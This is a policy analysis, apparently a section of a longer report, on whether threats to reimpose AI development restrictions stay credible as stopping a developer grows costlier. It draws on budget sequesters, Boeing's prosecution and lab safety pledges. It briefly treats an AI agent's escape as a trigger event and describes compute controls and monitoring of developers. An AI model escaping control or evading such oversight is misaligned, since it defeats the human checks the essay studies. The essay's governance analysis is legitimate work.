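Suppose an authority brings back a restriction only if the expected harm it avoids is greater than the cost of stopping the developer. In this invented example, the expected harm is $20 billion, such as a 5% chance of a $400 billion disaster. Stopping the developer costs $2 billion at first, and this cost doubles every six months.

At the start, the harm is $20 billion and the cost is $2 billion, so the threat to reimpose restrictions is easy to believe. The cost doubles every six months, so it matches the harm after about 20 months, and from then on the authority would rather back down. If the harm doubled every year, the cost would take about 40 months to catch up. If the harm also doubled every six months, it would stay at ten times the cost and the threat would remain believable.

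In general, let H and C be the initial harm and cost, and let h and c be their doubling times in months. If the harm grows more slowly than the cost, the threat fails after log<sub>2</sub>(H/C) ÷ (1/c − 1/h) months. If the harm is constant, 1/h is zero.

| Harm the authority can avoid | When the threat fails |
|---|---|
| $10 billion, constant | After about 14 months |
| $20 billion, constant | After about 20 months |
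| $40 billion, constant | After about 26 months |
| $20 billion, doubling every 12 months | After about 40 months |
| $20 billion, doubling every six months or faster | Never |

The result depends mainly on the assumption that harm grows more slowly than cost. The starting figures matter much less, since doubling the initial harm keeps the threat to reimpose restrictions believable for only another six months. Nobody has measured either growth rate for AI. If harm doubled every four months, as the length of tasks that models can complete does, the threat would become more believable over time.

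However, the authority should count only the harm it can still avoid. If half of the $20 billion came from models and know-how that the developer would keep, the avoidable harm would be $10 billion and the threat would fail after 14 months.

Developers can also influence the cost of reimposing restrictions. A developer that wanted to be hard to stop could sign up hospitals and government departments as quickly as possible, since each one that relied on its systems would strengthen the case against a halt. If this made the cost double every four months instead of six, the threat would fail after about 13 months. Raising money from the public could have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as facing cheaper competitors while seeking funds through stock offerings. A company halted in the middle of an offering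 could lose its funding as well as research time.

Two things would make the threat last longer. First, a trigger is evidence of danger. If an agent's escape raised the chance of disaster from 5% to 20%, the expected harm would be $80 billion, and the threat would last about 32 months. Second, an authority that keeps its word makes its threats to other developers more believable. If this were worth another $10 billion in avoided harm, the original 20 months would become about 23. Officials dealing with one difficult case may leave out that benefit, the omission that Kydland and Prescott describe.

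On the example ladder, the three probation periods take about six months. If the cost starts rising at the 5% step and the harm stays constant, the threat of snap-back fails about 14 months after the limit comes off. The suggested snap-back clause lasts five years, so it might have no practical force for most of that time.

### Automatic budget cuts, 1985 to 1990

The United States has tried binding itself to painful automatic action before. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 required the federal government to eliminate its budget deficit over six years. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* explains that the act set a deficit limit for each year but did not make the cuts needed to meet it. If Congress failed to meet a limit through legislation, an executive order would cancel enough spending to enforce it, a process called a sequester.

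The first sequester, in 1986, cut about $12 billion. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, it was the only significant one for the next quarter of a century. In 1987 Congress relaxed the targets and moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. By August 1990 the economy was slowing and the government was paying to rescue failed savings banks. The White House budget office estimated that the next sequester would have to cut about $85 billion, seven times as much as the first. That autumn Congress abandoned the deficit targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget Sequesters*, it replaced them with limits on annually approved spending and a rule that new tax cuts and benefits had to be offset elsewhere in the budget.

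This looks much like the model, since the government carried out the threat when doing so was easy and changed the law when it became hard. But the threat may still have restrained spending. Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, calculated that federal spending had grown by 1.4% a year after inflation since the act, compared with 4% a year between 1980 and 1985. He was arguing for the act, and his comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes. Stronger evidence is that Congress dropped the targets as part of a package that did reduce the deficit, and the prospect of an $85 billion cut was a strong reason to reach a deal.

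Even if a snap-back clause for AI failed to bring restrictions back, it could be useful in the same way, because a developer might accept expensive new safeguards to avoid a halt. The regulator would have to make sure the safeguards were in place before it agreed to drop the threat, since it would have much less leverage afterwards.

### Boeing's deferred prosecution, 2021 to 2026

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors charge a company but postpone the trial to give it time to improve, and can go ahead if it doesn't. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The department agreed not to pursue the charge if Boeing paid a settlement and complied with the agreement for three years.

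The Justice Department was in a very strong position to carry out its threat to prosecute Boeing. The company's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission covering every element of the charge, and the company had accepted that the department alone would decide whether Boeing had broken the agreement.

The door plug blew off a 737 MAX two days before the three years were due to end, as the families' lawyer points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.

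The Justice Department then gave up on a conviction. Its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) required Boeing to pay a further penalty of $243.6 million, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families, and invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. The rejected plea deal had already included that investment. A consultant chosen by Boeing replaced the independent monitor.

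O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that an appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear it.

The department's stated reason was that the settlement brought immediate benefits and avoided the risk of a trial. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), prosecutors argued a jury might acquit the company. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor called this claim of risk "unserious", given Boeing's signed admission. He also agreed with families that the settlement did not secure enough accountability to keep the flying public safe. But the law did not let him refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors.

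The damage a conviction would cause may have been part of the real reason. Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that a conviction could have jeopardised Boeing's status as a federal contractor, which would have hurt the government as well as the company. But Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) notes that the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea after President Trump took office. The public record doesn't show how much each factor contributed. When an AI developer judges a regulator's threat, a change of administration may matter as much as the developer's own growth.

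Delay can also weaken the threat of enforcement. The Justice Department dismissed its charge against Boeing "without prejudice", which normally means it can file the charge again. Some of the crash victims' families argued that the deadline for refiling had already passed, so Boeing could break the new agreement without facing this charge. Judge O'Connor did not decide whether they were right. A law on AI restrictions should pause any such deadline while a developer is on probation.

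The government did follow through on its smaller threat. The FAA held 737 MAX production at its original cap for about 21 months. This suggests that the same government may carry out a limited penalty while backing away from a severe one. However, the two agencies had different powers and aims, and the cap was easy to maintain while Boeing was building fewer aircraft than the cap allowed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

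A company that threatens to restrict itself hurts itself by carrying out the threat. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026 without having announced a pause under it.

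Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for narrowing its safety pledge. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that a pause by one developer could make the world "less safe", because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

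In the model's terms, Anthropic mainly argued that a pause would avoid little harm, or even add some, if its rivals continued. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The policy had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so outsiders who treated the pledge as binding were assuming a stronger commitment than Anthropic had made. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless saw a broken commitment, and that some stopped trusting any laboratory's safety pledges.

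Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. Nine months later it announced its 14-day wait for new models and its six-week delay to pretraining, though neither comes close to an open-ended pause. The fairly narrow lesson for a regulator is that a developer's promise to restrict itself is no substitute for a snap-back clause, because the developer may withdraw the promise when rivals make it hard to keep.

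### Threats that were carried out

Momentum has not always prevented a reversal. OpenAI halted frontier training for 11 days in September 2026, little more than three weeks after restarting its largest planned run and in the same month that it launched Astra, despite strong commercial reasons to continue. However, the halt was short, and OpenAI chose when it started and ended. The episode is good evidence that a developer will accept a brief reversal after a visible failure, but we don't know whether it would accept one that lasted months or that someone else ordered.

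The UN sanctions on Iran returned ten years after the deal, much later than the 20 months in the model. But the cost of restoring them hadn't grown as it does in the model. American sanctions had kept Iran from regaining much of its trade, so European companies had little business left to lose there by 2025. The case is therefore weaker evidence about a developer with millions of paying customers.

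Public opinion could also make a restriction easier to bring back. Wiblin cites polling showing that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. He expects that willingness to act could become 10 or 100 times greater after another shocking incident, and recommends drafting good legislation before then. A developer's political support may therefore collapse just when a trigger occurs. But the polling is about rules in general, and people might answer differently if a snap-back affected a service they used every day.

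### Remedies and their limits

A regulator's threat to reimpose restrictions is more believable if reimposing them is easier, if each reversal prevents more harm, or if the decision belongs to someone less likely to back down. The regulator should arrange this before the 5% step, when the developer has the least momentum and most wants permission, so it will accept terms that it would fight a year later.

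#### Money held in escrow

Escrow means that a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met. Boeing had to put its new penalty and the families' compensation into escrow within five business days of signing, months before the judge dismissed the charge, so the government didn't have to rely on Boeing to pay later. An AI developer could similarly deposit money before each step and lose it after a confirmed breach.

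Taking a deposit from escrow doesn't interrupt customers' services, so the threat to take it should remain credible as the developer grows. But the deposit will stop deterring breaches unless it grows too. If the gain from a breach doubled every six months, a deposit that matched it at the start would cover only about a tenth of it after 20 months. Tying the deposit to revenue would help, though a young company might not be able to afford a large enough one. Taking the money also doesn't stop the dangerous research, so escrow can support a snap-back but not replace it.

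#### Small reversals instead of a full stop

A small reversal is a more believable threat than a full halt only if it avoids more harm per dollar. At one point in the model, a full halt costs $20 billion and avoids $20 billion of harm. If moving down one step cost $5 billion and avoided $10 billion of harm, the regulator would have a clear reason to act, and the threat would stay believable for another six months. If it avoided only $5 billion, it would be no easier to justify than the halt.

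The 1986 sequester, the FAA's production cap and OpenAI's 11-day halt suggest that people will carry out limited reversals. The example ladder helps by letting developers keep selling existing models even at the lowest step, so a halt mainly deprives them of progress rather than revenue. But some dangers still call for a full halt, and the threat of a full halt is the most likely to fail.

#### Control over compute

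A regulator that controls the chips doesn't have to depend on the developer's cooperation. The control could be contractual or technical. Under a contract, for example, a cloud company could release compute for capability research in instalments, each requiring a certificate from the auditors. On technical controls, the AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country, but it still recommends software checks that a company could defeat only by tampering with its own data centres. For international agreements it wants stronger hardware, including devices that monitor network traffic and data centres refitted so that their chips can only run existing models. Refitting would also leave developers with fewer chips that they could switch to training in a day.

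These controls make a restriction easier to enforce, but they don't reduce the losses it causes society. A cloud company that loses rental income when it withholds chips may be as reluctant to act as any official. Contracts can be renegotiated, and neither a contract nor a network monitor can recover know-how or copied weights. The project also warns about "dark compute", chips outside the monitored system.

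#### Permission that lapses by default

Under the earlier proposal, a developer's licence lapses unless the regulator renews it, so inaction works against the developer. This helps if officials are hesitant to act, but not if they want to renew the licence, and a large developer can give them many reasons to. Legislators can also change the law that sets the default, as Congress did when it twice rewrote the automatic spending cuts it had enacted in 1985.

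In the United States, the obstacles that now make an AI law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. A repeal would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. But opponents could attach a repeal or an exemption to a government funding bill, the same route Wiblin recommends to supporters of AI rules.

#### An independent body with its own trigger

Governments have given many central banks control over interest rates, partly because elected politicians are tempted to abandon their promises about inflation. Governments could similarly give an independent body the power to reimpose AI restrictions, since it would not have to win an election or protect a share offering.

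Gramm-Rudman-Hollings shows one legal obstacle to snap-back clauses. The act originally gave the comptroller general, the head of Congress's audit office, the final say on the size of spending cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional because Congress could remove him and the task belonged to the executive branch. The 1987 revision gave the task to the White House budget office, which answers to the president and could avoid cuts with optimistic forecasts. Anyone drafting a snap-back clause for AI research would have to check who can dismiss the members of the body that enforces it and whether the constitution allows that body to issue orders.

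The decision on what follows a breach must be as independent as the finding itself. In Boeing's case, the Justice Department found a breach but chose not to prosecute, and the judge couldn't force it to. The example ladder avoids this gap because confirming a listed event is enough to restore the lower limit. A legislature could still cut the confirming body's budget or leave its seats empty.

#### Equal treatment of competitors

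Limits on all developers would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because no developer would fall behind a domestic rival by complying. But halting the whole industry is more disruptive than halting one developer. If a single developer moves down a step, its customers can switch to competitors with newer models. An industry-wide halt holds back every supplier and gives them all the same reason to lobby against it.

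The best compromise is probably to apply the same stages and snap-back triggers to every developer, but to reimpose restrictions only on one that sets off a trigger. Reimposing them across the industry would be justified if auditors found a weakness that other developers shared. Common limits could also protect large companies from newcomers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warned in Tom's Hardware against letting developers form a "safety cartel". That risk would be lower if the regulator wrote the limits and exempted companies too small to train frontier models.

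Domestic rules don't bind foreign companies, and fear of losing to them may be the strongest pressure on a government to back down. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told the site that American companies' calls for a slower pace reflect both safety concerns and commercial anxiety about these cheaper rivals. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress depends on copying American models and methods. A nine-week reversal would use up about a sixth of that year. A much longer reversal would be less credible, because the project expects that the United States could speed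 up again if China were about to take the lead.
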